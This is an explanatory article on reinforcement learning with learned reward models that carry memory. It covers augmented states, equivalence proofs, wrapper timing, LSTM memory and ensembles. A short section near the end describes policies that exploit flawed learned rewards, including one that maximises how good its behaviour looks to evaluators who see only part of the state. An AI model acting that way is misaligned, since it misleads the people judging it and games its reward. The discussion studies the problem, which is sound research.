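# Training a policy on a learned reward that has memory: giving the policy the reward model's hidden state

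## Reward models that remember: the setting and the terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. Researchers then train a second system, the reward model, on human judgements of the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns from the reward model's scores. Some reward models carry a memory from one step of an episode to the next, so the same action can score well or badly depending on what happened earlier. An agent that observes only its present situation cannot predict which score it will get. The usual remedy is to give the agent the reward model's memory as an extra input, but this causes problems when the reward model changes during training or when the agent learns to influence the memory.

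### Decision processes, policies and values

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard framework, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The agent receives a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. "Markov" means that, given the present state, earlier events add no information about what comes next.

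A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In an MDP it needs only the current state as input, and such a policy is called memoryless. The agent aims for a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 15 steps from now counts as 0.86. The value function $V(s)$ is the average return a policy earns when it starts from state $s$.

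Many algorithms learn values by bootstrapping. They move the estimate $V(s_t)$ towards the target $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, which also contains an estimate, so an error about one state spreads to the states that lead to it. Many also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ from which the learner draws random batches. The learner can then use each transition many times. The buffer also separates each transition from the rest of its episode, which does no harm as long as $s$ contains all the relevant information.

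Most of the literature assumes that the reward, too, depends only on the current state and action, though Murphy notes that in general it will not. His example comes from the video game Minecraft, where a single frame rarely shows whether the agent has carried out an instruction such as shearing a sheep for its wool. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) formalizes this with a decision process identical to an MDP except that the reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far as its input. One example is a care robot that earns a reward for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The reward depends on when the patient took the previous pill, which a snapshot of the patient swallowing one doesn't show. A reward that depends on earlier events in this way is called non-Markovian.

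### Learning a reward from labels

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips of an agent at work, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their reward model $\hat r$ is a neural network that assigns a reward to every step, and the score of a clip is the sum over its steps. The Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Elo ratings used in chess, turns the two sums into the probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$:

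$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

When the sums differ by one point, the formula predicts that the higher-scoring clip wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until the predicted probabilities match the collected answers as closely as possible.

A label can also apply to a whole trajectory, the full record of states and actions in an episode. The evaluator watches to the end and gives one number, and the model is trained to produce step rewards that add up to it. With either kind of label, nobody scores individual steps. The step rewards are inferred by fitting the model to the labels, and the model's rule for combining steps limits which rewards can be found.

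In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) identify two assumptions in the usual answer, that the reward for a step depends only on the state and action at that step and that every step counts equally towards the total. They doubt both because what people see early in a clip can affect how they rate what follows, and striking moments weigh more heavily than dull ones. Christiano and colleagues had already relaxed the first assumption for Atari games by letting the reward depend on the last four observations. In a footnote, they also suggested using a recurrent neural network, which passes information from step to step, for cases where the whole sequence matters.

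*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the reward model on people's choices and their reasons for them. As in earlier work, the policy that learns from this reward still takes only the current state as input.

### A reward with a hidden state

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that steps are independent. One of its test problems, the Key task, shows why.

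An agent moves in a square with sides of length 1. At each step it can move 0.1 up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and a little random noise disturbs the motion. A key zone lies near the bottom of the square and a treasure zone near the top, each 0.2 wide and 0.2 high. An episode lasts 100 steps. Each step inside the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already visited the key zone in that episode, and 0 otherwise. The state contains only the agent's position, so it doesn't record whether the agent has visited the key zone.

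An agent that fetches the key and then spends its last 80 steps in the treasure zone earns 80, while one that goes straight to the treasure earns nothing, even if it stays there longer. No fixed score per position can reproduce this, because the scores would add up to the same total for two episodes that visit the same positions in opposite orders. Only the episode that reaches the key zone before the treasure zone earns anything. Early and colleagues fitted a memoryless reward model to this task, and its mean squared error in predicting the returns of unseen trajectories was 7.76, compared with 0.39 for one of their models with memory.

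Their general model adds a hidden state $h$, which accumulates over the episode and enters the reward:

$$G(\xi) = R(s_0, a_0, h_1) + R(s_1, a_1, h_2) + \dots + R(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, h_T), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Key task |
|---|---|---|
| $\xi$ | A trajectory of $T$ state–action pairs | 100 positions and moves |
| $G(\xi)$ | The evaluator's score for the whole trajectory | Number of steps in the treasure zone with the key |
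| $s_t, a_t$ | Environment state and action at step $t$ | Position and move |
| $h_t$ | Hidden state: the memory on arrival at step $t$ | 0 without the key, 1 with it |
| $\delta$ | Rule that updates the memory | Sets $h$ to 1 in the key zone, otherwise leaves it alone |
| $h_0$ | Memory at the start of every episode | 0 |
| $R$ | Reward for one step, given the memory | $h_{t+1}$ inside the treasure zone, 0 elsewhere |

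The index on $h$ is one ahead because each step first updates the memory, then computes the reward from the updated memory, and then moves the environment to $s_{t+1}$. If $R$ ignores $h$, the formula reduces to the ordinary sum of independent rewards.

The right-hand column of the table describes the true rule, which the reward model has to recover from scored trajectories. $R$, $\delta$ and $h_0$ are all unknown at the outset. Early and colleagues learn the three together, by minimising the squared gap between labels and predictions over a dataset of $N$ trajectories, where primes mark the learned versions:

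$$\min_{R',\, \delta',\, h'_0} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( G(\xi_i) - \sum_{t} R'(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}, h'_{i,t+1}) \Big)^2$$

The labels contain no direct information about $h$. They constrain the totals but don't determine how the memory encodes the past. A reward model that stores "has the key" as 0 and "no key" as 1 fits just as well as one that does the reverse, provided that its $R'$ uses the same encoding.

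Early and colleagues implement the memory with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers forward from each item to the next. Learned gates, which act as multipliers between 0 and 1, control how much of the old vector to keep at each step and how much new information to add. The vector serves as $h$, and the gates serve as $\delta$. In the Key task, the vector has only two entries.

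A program that applied the true rule produced all the labels in these experiments, so Early and colleagues could check the learned rewards and memory against a known answer. Because the memory was built in, the experiments cannot show how much of it real people's judgements contain.

### What the hidden state stands for, and the spectator condition

In the Key task, $h$ is a fact about the world that the state omits. It can also be a fact about the evaluator, such as a mood, a recollection or a bias. Early and colleagues give several examples. A judge at a gymnastics display keeps track of which manoeuvre the performer has reached, even if nobody could define exactly when one ends and the next begins. The owner of an assistant robot may prefer a different driving style depending on mood. Holidaymakers who give a trip a star rating tend to overweight its best or worst moment and its end, which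 psychologists call the peak-end rule. Their enjoyment of each moment might be Markovian, with memory needed only to add the moments up. The equations are the same whether $h$ describes the world or the evaluator, and Early and colleagues treat the choice between these readings as a matter of taste.

Either way, the hidden state may depend on everything that happens in the environment, but it must not directly affect the environment. Early and colleagues describe a secondary system that "spectates" on events, so we can call this rule the spectator condition. Given $s_t$ and $a_t$, the next state $s_{t+1}$ does not depend on $h$. The definition used by Thiébaux and colleagues includes the same restriction, since it changes the reward of an MDP but not its dynamics.

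The Key task satisfies the condition because carrying the key does not affect how the agent moves. If the treasure were behind a door that only the key could open, the same upward step from the same position would succeed with the key and fail without it. $h$ would then affect the next state, and the condition would not hold. The condition excludes only this direct effect, with state and action held fixed. A policy that receives $h$ can still act on it, so $h$ can affect later states through the agent's actions.

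This sets the case apart from partial observability in general. In a partially observable MDP, the agent observes only part of the environment's state, and the part it misses helps determine what happens next. Situations that call for different actions can therefore look identical to the policy, which is called aliasing. Murphy gives the example of a door in a maze that could be in any of several places, each calling for a different action. An optimal agent would have to maintain a belief state, a probability distribution over the environment's possible states, and Murphy calls computing that belief and the resulting policy "wildly intractable". *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) studies an even broader class of problems, in which the next observation and the reward may both depend on the entire history. Its example is a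 chatbot, because what the user says next depends on the whole conversation. The agent has to learn its own summary of the past while it learns to act.

Under the spectator condition, with the environment's state fully visible, the agent's problem is much easier. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and only the reward depends on anything more. A learned reward model holds that extra information in its hidden state, which is easy to compute. The agent starts from $h_0$ and applies $\delta$ to update it with $(s_0, a_0)$, then $(s_1, a_1)$, and so on. The agent has observed these states and taken these actions itself, and the update is deterministic, so it can compute the hidden state exactly and doesn't have to estimate a belief. Joining the hidden state to the environment state gives the augmented state $(s, h)$, in which the problem is an ordinary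 MDP again.

That exactness holds for the learned $h$ but not for a human evaluator's mood. A passenger who slept badly starts the drive in a mood that no record of the drive contains, whereas the model starts every episode from the same $h_0$. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel in annoyance breaks the spectator condition, because their mood then affects where the car goes. In both cases the reward model's memory can still be computed, but it may poorly represent the person whose judgement it is supposed to capture.

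## Why a policy needs the reward model's memory

A policy without access to the reward model's memory can miss most of the available reward, even in a tiny environment. For example, suppose a corridor has three cells, L, M and R from left to right, and an agent starts at M and makes four moves. Each move goes one cell left or right, but a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent picks up a key by visiting L. Every move that ends in R gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. The environment state $s$ is the agent's cell, the reward model's hidden state $h$ is 1 with the key and 0 without it, and rewards are not discounted.

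A policy that sees both the cell and the key can earn 2:

| Move | Cell and memory before the move | Action | Cell after the move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (M, 0) | left | L | 0 |
| 2 | (L, 0) | right | M | 0 |
| 3 | (M, 1) | right | R | 1 |
| 4 | (R, 1) | right | R | 1 |

The rule $h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$ registers a visit to L one step after the agent arrives, so $h$ changes from 0 to 1 during the second move. No policy can earn more than 2, because the agent needs at least three moves to reach R through L.

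A deterministic policy that sees only the cell makes the same move every time the agent is at M. The agent can therefore reach L or R but not both, so it earns 0. It should go left on its first visit to M and right on its second, but the policy's input is the same on both visits.

Choosing at random helps a little. Suppose the policy goes left at M with probability $p$, and right at both L and R, which are its best moves there. The agent fetches the key first with probability $p$. Back at M, it heads for R with probability $1-p$ and arrives in time to earn 2. If it goes right on the first move, too few moves remain to fetch the key and return. The expected total is therefore $2p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, a quarter of what the policy with memory earns.

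*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives another case where randomness helps. The environment has three states, and the agent observes nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best fixed policy picks one of its two actions with probability about 0.39. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so a policy that gains by randomizing is missing information it could use.

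In the corridor, a clock could supply that information. An agent following the fixed plan "left, right, right, right" earns 2 without looking at the key or even at the cell, because moves never fail and the step number therefore determines everything that has happened. Sinha and Mahajan make the same point with an endless row of cells. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent on, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The correct action varies along the row in a pattern that the agent's observations don't reveal. A fixed list of actions is optimal and earns 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, whereas their formula for the best deterministic policy based only on the current observation gives about 4.

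This substitute works less well when moves can fail at random. Suppose each move in the corridor fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent where it was. The fixed plan now earns 1.60 on average, compared with 1.68 for the policy that sees the cell and the key, because the plan continues to R even when the first move has failed. A policy that sees the cell and the step number still earns 1.68, because an agent without the key after two moves has no time left to earn anything.

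With five moves, even that policy is suboptimal. After two moves, an agent at M has either fetched the key and come back, and should go right, or slipped twice, and should go left. The cell and the clock are the same in both cases, so the policy needs the memory to choose correctly. The loss without it is small, from 2.668 to 2.661, because two slips in a row are rare.

### Turning the problem back into an MDP

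The idea of adding memory to the state is older than learned reward models. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) studied planning problems where the reward depends on history, such as a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody has asked for it. The best action in such a problem may depend on anything in the past, so a policy has to map whole histories to actions. Searching through such policies takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Bacchus and colleagues therefore looked for an ordinary MDP with more states and the same solution.

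Thiébaux and colleagues later stated what "the same" requires. Let $D$ be the original process, with states $s$, and $D'$ an MDP with expanded states $s'$. A mapping $\tau$ takes each expanded state to the original state it extends. Thiébaux and colleagues call $D'$ equivalent to $D$ if it meets four conditions:

1. **Start.** The initial expanded state extends the initial original state: $\tau(s'_0) = s_0$.
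2. **Actions.** The agent has the same actions available in $s'$ as in $\tau(s')$.
3. **Transitions.** Whenever the original process can move from $s_1$ to $s_2$, each expanded version of $s_1$ has exactly one matching successor among the expanded versions of $s_2$, and every action leads there with the same probability as in the original.
4. **Rewards.** Along any matching pair of state sequences, the reward attached to the current expanded state equals the reward that the original process gives for the whole history so far.

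The augmented state $(s, h)$ fits this scheme. The mapping $\tau$ deletes the memory, so $\tau(s, h) = s$. The initial state is $(s_0, h_0)$ and the actions stay the same. The transition probabilities are

$$P'\big((s_{\text{next}}, h_{\text{next}}) \mid (s, h), a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s_{\text{next}} \mid s, a) & \text{if } h_{\text{next}} = \delta(h, s, a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

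This step uses the spectator condition, because $P$ on the right-hand side does not depend on $h$. The reward $R(s, a, \delta(h, s, a))$ depends only on the current augmented state and action, as an MDP requires.

Thiébaux and colleagues let the reward depend on the states visited but not on the actions taken. A reward model's memory may also depend on actions, so two actions that lead from the same $s$ to the same next state can produce different memories. The third condition then has to hold for each action separately, and the sequences to match must include actions as well as states. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses histories of states and actions and proves the corresponding result for monitors that track a written specification and output rewards.

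The proof that solving $D'$ also solves $D$ has four steps.

First, the histories of the two processes match one to one, because both processes start in matching states and each action and next state then determine exactly one next expanded state. Matching histories are equally probable if the agent chooses the same actions.

Second, the rewards along matching histories are equal. An agent in the original process can follow a policy $\pi'$ for the MDP by tracking the current expanded state and acting on it. The resulting policy $\pi$ therefore has the same value as $\pi'$, so $V_\pi(s_0) = V_{\pi'}(s'_0)$.

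Third, the translation also works in reverse. Any policy for the original process, however it uses history, can run in the expanded MDP by ignoring the added labels and get the same reward.

In an MDP, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as every policy that uses the full history, including those that randomize and change over time. Jamieson presents this theorem in a University of Washington lecture course and calls it surprising because it covers such a broad range of policies. It holds because the same futures are possible after any two histories that end in the same state, so whatever works best after one works equally well after the other.

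Together these steps give

$$\max_{\text{policies on } (s,h)} V \;=\; \max_{\substack{\text{history-dependent} \\ \text{policies in } D'}} V \;=\; \max_{\substack{\text{history-dependent} \\ \text{policies in } D}} V .$$

An optimal policy on $(s, h)$ is therefore optimal among all policies, including those that remember the entire episode. Bacchus and colleagues state this as a corollary.

Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate the construction with a two-state process. A proposition $p$ is false in $s_0$, where the agent starts, and true in $s_1$. In $s_0$, action $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.1 and action $b$ does with probability 0.5. In $s_1$, the agent can stay or go back. It receives a reward only the first time $p$ is true. The current state doesn't show whether the agent has already received the reward, but adding a bit that records whether $p$ has been true before supplies this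 information. The equivalent MDP has four states, one for each combination of state and bit, and gives the reward only when the agent is in $s_1$ and $p$ has not been true before.

### The Bellman equation on the augmented state

Since the augmented problem is an MDP, its optimal values satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

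$$Q^*(s, h, a) = R(s, a, h^+) + \gamma \sum_{s_{\text{next}}} P(s_{\text{next}} \mid s, a)\, V^*(s_{\text{next}}, h^+), \qquad V^*(s, h) = \max_a Q^*(s, h, a),$$

where $h^+ = \delta(h, s, a)$ is the updated memory. $Q^*(s, h, a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. As the lecture notes *MDP Basics* explain, a discount factor below 1 guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution, and any policy that always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ is optimal.

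The updated memory appears twice on the right-hand side, once in the immediate reward and once in the value of what follows. The second appearance makes the agent fetch the key. Moving to L gives no immediate reward, but it leads to situations with $h = 1$, which have higher values. In the corridor without slips, standing at M with four moves remaining has value 4 with the key, where the best move is right, and value 2 without it, where the best move is left. A value function that depended only on the cell would have to give both situations the same value.

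In fixed-length episodes like the corridor's, values depend on how many moves remain, so the state generally needs to include the step number too. The corridor's best policy does not need it, because going left at M without the key and right everywhere else is optimal at every step.

The proofs of Bacchus and colleagues and of Thiébaux and colleagues assume finitely many states, whereas an LSTM's memory is a vector of real numbers. The assumption still holds if the environment has finitely many states and actions and a maximum episode length, because $h_0$ is fixed and $\delta$ is deterministic, so $h$ can take only finitely many values. For continuous states in general, Sinha and Mahajan note that a similar equation holds under technical assumptions.

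### When a summary of the past is enough

The hidden state is one possible summary of the past among many, and Kar and colleagues give a general condition for a summary to be good enough. Let $\eta_t$ stand for the full history, meaning every observation and action up to and including step $t$. The agent updates a summary $z_t$ from its previous value, its last action and the new observation. Kar and colleagues call the update rule ideal if there are functions $f_t$ and $g_t$ for which two equations hold at every step:

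$$\text{reward}(\eta_t) = f_t(z_t, a_t), \qquad \Pr(o_{t+1} \mid \eta_t) = g_t(o_{t+1};\, z_t, a_t).$$

If the summary $z_t$ and the current action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next observation, the best policy that sees only $z_t$ earns as much reward as the best policy that sees everything.

Their proof takes any history-dependent policy $\pi$ and builds a replacement that uses only the summary. Suppose that, averaged over all the histories that lead to a certain value of $z_t$, the policy $\pi$ goes left 30% of the time. The replacement goes left with probability 0.3 whenever it sees that value. An induction over the steps shows that the two policies produce every pair $(z_t, a_t)$ with the same probability:

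- At the first step this holds by construction, because the first observation has the same distribution under both.
- If it holds at step $t$, the second equation guarantees that the next observation, and so the next summary, has the same distribution under both policies. The replacement then copies the action frequencies of $\pi$, so the pairs match at step $t+1$ too.

The first equation shows that the expected reward depends only on these pairs, so it is the same for both policies. This argument applies to finite episodes and to rewards that depend on actions. The replacement policy may use a different rule at each step, which again amounts to giving the policy the current time step as an input.

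For a reward model with memory, the summary $z_t = (s_t, h_t)$ passes both tests because the reward is $R(s_t, a_t, \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t))$ and the next state depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. If the spectator condition fails, the second test can fail too. In the locked-door version of the Key task, the pair $(s, h)$ would still be enough if $h$ recorded exactly whether the agent had the key. But training a reward model does not ensure that its memory contains the information needed to predict the environment.

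A summary must also contain the information needed to update it. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) require the added variables to be "sufficient" to determine the reward and "dynamically closed", meaning their next values follow from the current variables and state. Suppose a reward depends on whether a light was on two steps ago. One bit recording that fact determines the current reward, but updating it for the next step requires a second bit recording whether the light was on one step ago. The full memory of a recurrent reward model is dynamically closed by design, since $\delta$ computes each value from the previous one.

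### When the policy can do without the memory

These theorems show that the memory is enough, but not that every policy needs it. It is unnecessary in three common situations.

The environment state may already contain the information in the reward model's memory. If the corridor's state included a picture showing whether the agent holds the key, the policy could read $h$ from it. The layout can also make the memory redundant, because an agent that starts at L always has the key by the time it reaches M or R.

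The memory may also affect the reward without affecting the best action. In the two-state example of Thiébaux and colleagues, the reward function needs the extra bit but the policy doesn't. Action $b$ reaches $s_1$ sooner, and with a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing it earns 0.82 on average, compared with 0.47 for always choosing $a$. Once the agent has collected the reward, no action can earn any more, so $b$ is optimal in $s_0$ whatever the bit's value. The bit still affects the value of $s_0$, which is 0.82 before the agent collects the reward and 0 afterwards.

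Bacchus and colleagues describe a more practical case in their 1997 paper. An agent earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order, so the reward depends on when the order came in. If the weather makes any delivery too risky, the best policy is to stay put, and it can ignore the time of the order. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) gives a general upper limit on how much history a policy needs. There is always an optimal policy that uses no more history than the rewards or the next observations depend on, whichever goes further back. The policy may need much less.

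Finally, a coarser summary may predict the rewards just as well. An LSTM might encode "has the key" as many slightly different vectors, depending on when the agent picked it up, although one bit would do. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example in which a direct translation into an MDP also stores more than it needs to. The reward requires that $q$ is true now and that $p$ was true two steps ago. The translation yields eight states, but six are enough. Once $p$ is true and $q$ is false, $q$ can never become true, so the agent can no longer earn the reward and the MDP doesn't need to keep tracking the past.

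In *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) construct the coarsest summary that keeps rewards exact. They study processes where the visible state evolves on its own, as under the spectator condition, and each visible move rearranges a finite set of hidden modes. The procedure first groups modes that give equal rewards for every action in the same visible state. It then repeatedly splits any group whose members lead to different groups after the same visible move, until no more splits are needed. In one test problem, this reduced 216 states to 25 without changing any reward or optimal value.

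Smaller summaries are useful because the augmented state space can be very large. Bacchus and colleagues point out in *Rewarding Behaviors* that a reward for something that was true $n$ steps ago may require $2^n$ versions of a state, because the agent has to remember whether it was true at each of the last $n$ steps. For $n = 10$, that is 1,024 versions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) adds that the standard construction treats each pair of state and memory as an indivisible unit. The environment behaves the same way whatever the memory contains, but a learner that treats the pairs as unrelated has to relearn that behaviour for each pair.

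Zhang and colleagues also give a test for when the policy does need the memory. They call two memory values decision separated if, in the same visible state, no action is optimal for both. A policy that cannot tell the two apart must use the same action probabilities for each, so it is suboptimal for at least one. If every pair of memory values that can occur in a visible state is decision separated, an optimal policy needs at least as many distinct memory values there. They prove this for a class of processes that excludes a key the agent keeps for good, because picking it up merges two modes instead of rearranging them, but the same reasoning applies to the key. In an endless, discounted version of the corridor, the only optimal move at M is left without the key and right with it, so every policy that is optimal in both situations must distinguish them.

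The kind of memory matters as well as its size. In another test problem, the correct final answer depends on the order in which the agent travelled around two loops. A learner that saw only the current observation succeeded 35% of the time, and one that counted its trips around each loop succeeded 54%. A learner with a three-valued memory that kept track of the order always succeeded.

### Optimal for the learned reward

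In these theorems, "optimal" means optimal for the reward model's $R$ and $\delta$, so the person who supplied the labels may not approve of the optimal policy.

Suppose the agent happened to begin every labelled episode in the corridor by moving to L. A reward model could then fit all the labels with a memory that switches on after the first move, wherever that move leads. The augmented state $(s, h)$ built from this memory gives a valid MDP, and the Bellman equation has a solution. The optimal policy goes straight to R and stays there, earning 3 from the reward model for its second, third and fourth moves, but it earns 0 under the true rule because it never fetches the key.

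More labels won't necessarily close the gap if the evaluators lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a case where the policy observes the full state of the environment but the people judging it see only part. Even with unlimited comparisons between trajectories, a policy that is optimal for the learned return maximizes how good its behaviour looks to the evaluators, given what they believe is happening in the part they can't see.

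The evaluator's own state, such as a passenger's mood after a bad night's sleep, is another source of error. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) cites neuroscience evidence that hidden internal states affect how people respond to what they see, and treats these states as part of what determines the reward. Giving the policy access to $h$ lets it respond to the reward model's estimate of the evaluator's state, including any mistakes in that estimate.

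## How the augmented state is built from a learned reward model

Giving the reward model's memory to the policy takes only a thin layer of code. Early and colleagues put this layer, a "wrapper", between the agent and an environment that supplies no reward of its own. The wrapper runs the trained reward model alongside the environment and gives the agent both the reward and the memory:

1. At the start of an episode, the wrapper resets the environment, sets the memory to $h_0$ and passes $(s_0, h_0)$ to the agent.
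2. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ on the basis of $(s_t, h_t)$.
3. The wrapper updates the memory: $h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$.
4. It computes the reward: $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$.
5. It sends $a_t$ to the environment, which moves to $s_{t+1}$.
6. It returns $r_t$ and the joined observation $(s_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the episode ends.

Joining means placing the numbers side by side. In the Key task, this expands the observation from two numbers, the coordinates of the agent's position, to four.

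The learning algorithm needs no changes. For the Key task and three similar ones, Early and colleagues used a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learns a value for each possible move. For Lunar Lander, a spacecraft simulation with continuous throttles, they used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a policy network alongside its value network. Both algorithms draw random batches of 128 transitions from a replay buffer. Each transition $((s_t, h_t), a_t, r_t, (s_{t+1}, h_{t+1}))$ contains everything the update needs, so sampling them out of order does no harm as long as the reward model stays fixed. With a fixed dataset of recorded episodes, the wrapper can run through each episode in order and store the hidden states before the transitions are shuffled.

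### Getting the timing right

The wrapper diagram in Early and colleagues' paper pairs $s_t$ with $h_{t+1}$. The agent cannot use that pair to choose $a_t$, because $h_{t+1}$ depends on $a_t$. A footnote in their appendix confirms the order in the steps above. The agent therefore receives $h_{t+1}$ together with $s_{t+1}$, and $a_{t+1}$ is the first action that $h_{t+1}$ can influence.

Giving the policy the hidden state one step late can cancel the benefit of including it. In the three-cell corridor, an agent that fetches the key from L is back at M after two moves, with $h_2 = 1$. If the wrapper paired the new state with the old memory, $h_1 = 0$, the agent would observe $(M, 0)$, as it did at the start. A deterministic policy would then go left again and earn 0 instead of 2 over its four moves.

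It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and give the reward model $s_{t+1}$ together with $a_t$, a pairing that did not occur in its training data. Environment software typically returns only the new state after an action, so the wrapper has to keep its own copy of $s_t$.

The hidden state also needs to be reset at the start of each episode. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that an LSTM's hidden state silently carries over into the next episode unless the software marks where episodes begin. In the corridor, an agent that inherited $h = 1$ from the previous episode could go straight to R and collect 4 from the reward model, even though it would earn nothing under the true rule.

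The wrapper also has to keep running after training ends. An ordinary policy no longer needs a reward once it stops learning, but a policy on $(s, h)$ still needs $\delta$ to update $h$. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes the same requirement for agents that balance several goals and whose augmented state includes the rewards collected so far. A robot trained in a laboratory, for example, may have received rewards that depended on motion trackers its new workplace lacks. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a reward model to replace the missing signal.

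The paper's example shows why a policy should train with the same memory that it will have later. One of the first moves available to an agent earns 4 points towards one of two goals, at random. Its second move earns 4 points towards whichever goal it chooses, and its final score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that makes this first move and sees its rewards always balances the goals and scores 4. A reward model predicts the average for the first move, 2 points towards each goal, whichever goal received the points. An agent that relies on this prediction chooses the wrong goal half the time and averages 2. A different first move would have guaranteed it 3, and a policy trained on the predictions from the start could have learned to make that move.

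With a learned $h$, the wrapper needs only states and actions, but they must be the same measurements that the reward model received in training. If the model used variables that exist only in a simulator, a physical robot cannot update the memory.

### The two vectors inside an LSTM

The policy also needs the whole memory, and for an LSTM that is more than the vector from which the model computes its reward. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, an output vector $m$ and a cell vector $c$. At each step it computes

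$$c_{t+1} = f_t \odot c_t + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = o_t \odot \tanh(c_{t+1}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ control how much of the old cell the network keeps, how much new content $\tilde{c}_t$ it adds and how much of the result it outputs. The network computes the gates and the new content from the current state and action and from $m_t$. The reward depends on the output vector, but the next output also depends on the cell.

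Two different cell states $c$ can produce the same output $m$. In an LSTM with a single unit, a cell state of 0.55 with the output gate almost fully open gives an output of about 0.50, and so does a cell state of 2 with the gate at 0.52. If the next step keeps the cell state as it is and opens the gate fully, the outputs become 0.50 and 0.96, and the rewards can differ too. A policy that receives only $m$ cannot distinguish these situations, so the reward is not Markovian in $(s, m)$. It becomes Markovian when the memory is the pair $h = (m, c)$.

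The two-unit LSTMs used by Early and colleagues have four numbers in memory, two in the hidden state and two in the cell state. Their paper describes a two-dimensional hidden state and does not mention the cell. An LSTM's "hidden state" commonly means its output vector, so their policies may have received only half of the memory. This may not have hurt performance much. When they plotted the hidden states for the Key task, those with the key and those without it formed separate groups, so the policy could use the hidden state to tell whether the agent had the key.

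A policy that remembered the previous step could calculate the cell vector. The old output and the last state and action determine the gate $o_t$, and dividing the new output by this gate gives $\tanh(c_{t+1})$. Passing the policy both the output and cell vectors is simpler. PyTorch's reinforcement-learning tools already store both together and set them to zero when an episode begins. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, avoids the problem because it carries only one vector.

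### Several reward models at once

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and averaged their rewards, which reduces the effect of any one model's errors. If the models have memories, each of the $K$ members updates its own, and the average reward is

$$\bar{r}_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}\big(s_t, a_t, h^{(k)}_{t+1}\big), \qquad h^{(k)}_{t+1} = \delta^{(k)}\big(h^{(k)}_t, s_t, a_t\big).$$

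The augmented state is $(s, h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(K)})$. Three LSTMs with 64 units each would add 384 numbers to the observation, counting both the hidden and cell vectors.

Averaging the ensemble members' memories to save space doesn't work, because two members may encode the key in opposite ways. Their average is then 0.5 with or without the key, so the policy gets no information about the key from it. Passing on a single member's memory is safer, since it may contain most of what the others record, but the average reward can still change in ways that can't be predicted from that memory alone.

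### Reward models that read a window of steps

A transformer is a neural network that relates the steps of a sequence to one another directly, through learned attention weights. It has no direct counterpart to an $h$ that moves forward in time, which is partly why Early and colleagues preferred LSTMs. Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer computes the reward at step $t$ from the last $H$ transitions, $(s_{t-H+1}, a_{t-H+1}), \dots, (s_t, a_t)$.

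The window itself is then the memory. For the reward to be Markovian, the policy needs the current state and the $H-1$ state–action pairs before it. The function $\delta$ adds the newest pair and drops the oldest. Kim and colleagues used $H = 100$. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables and 3 action variables, the 99 earlier pairs contain 1,386 numbers.

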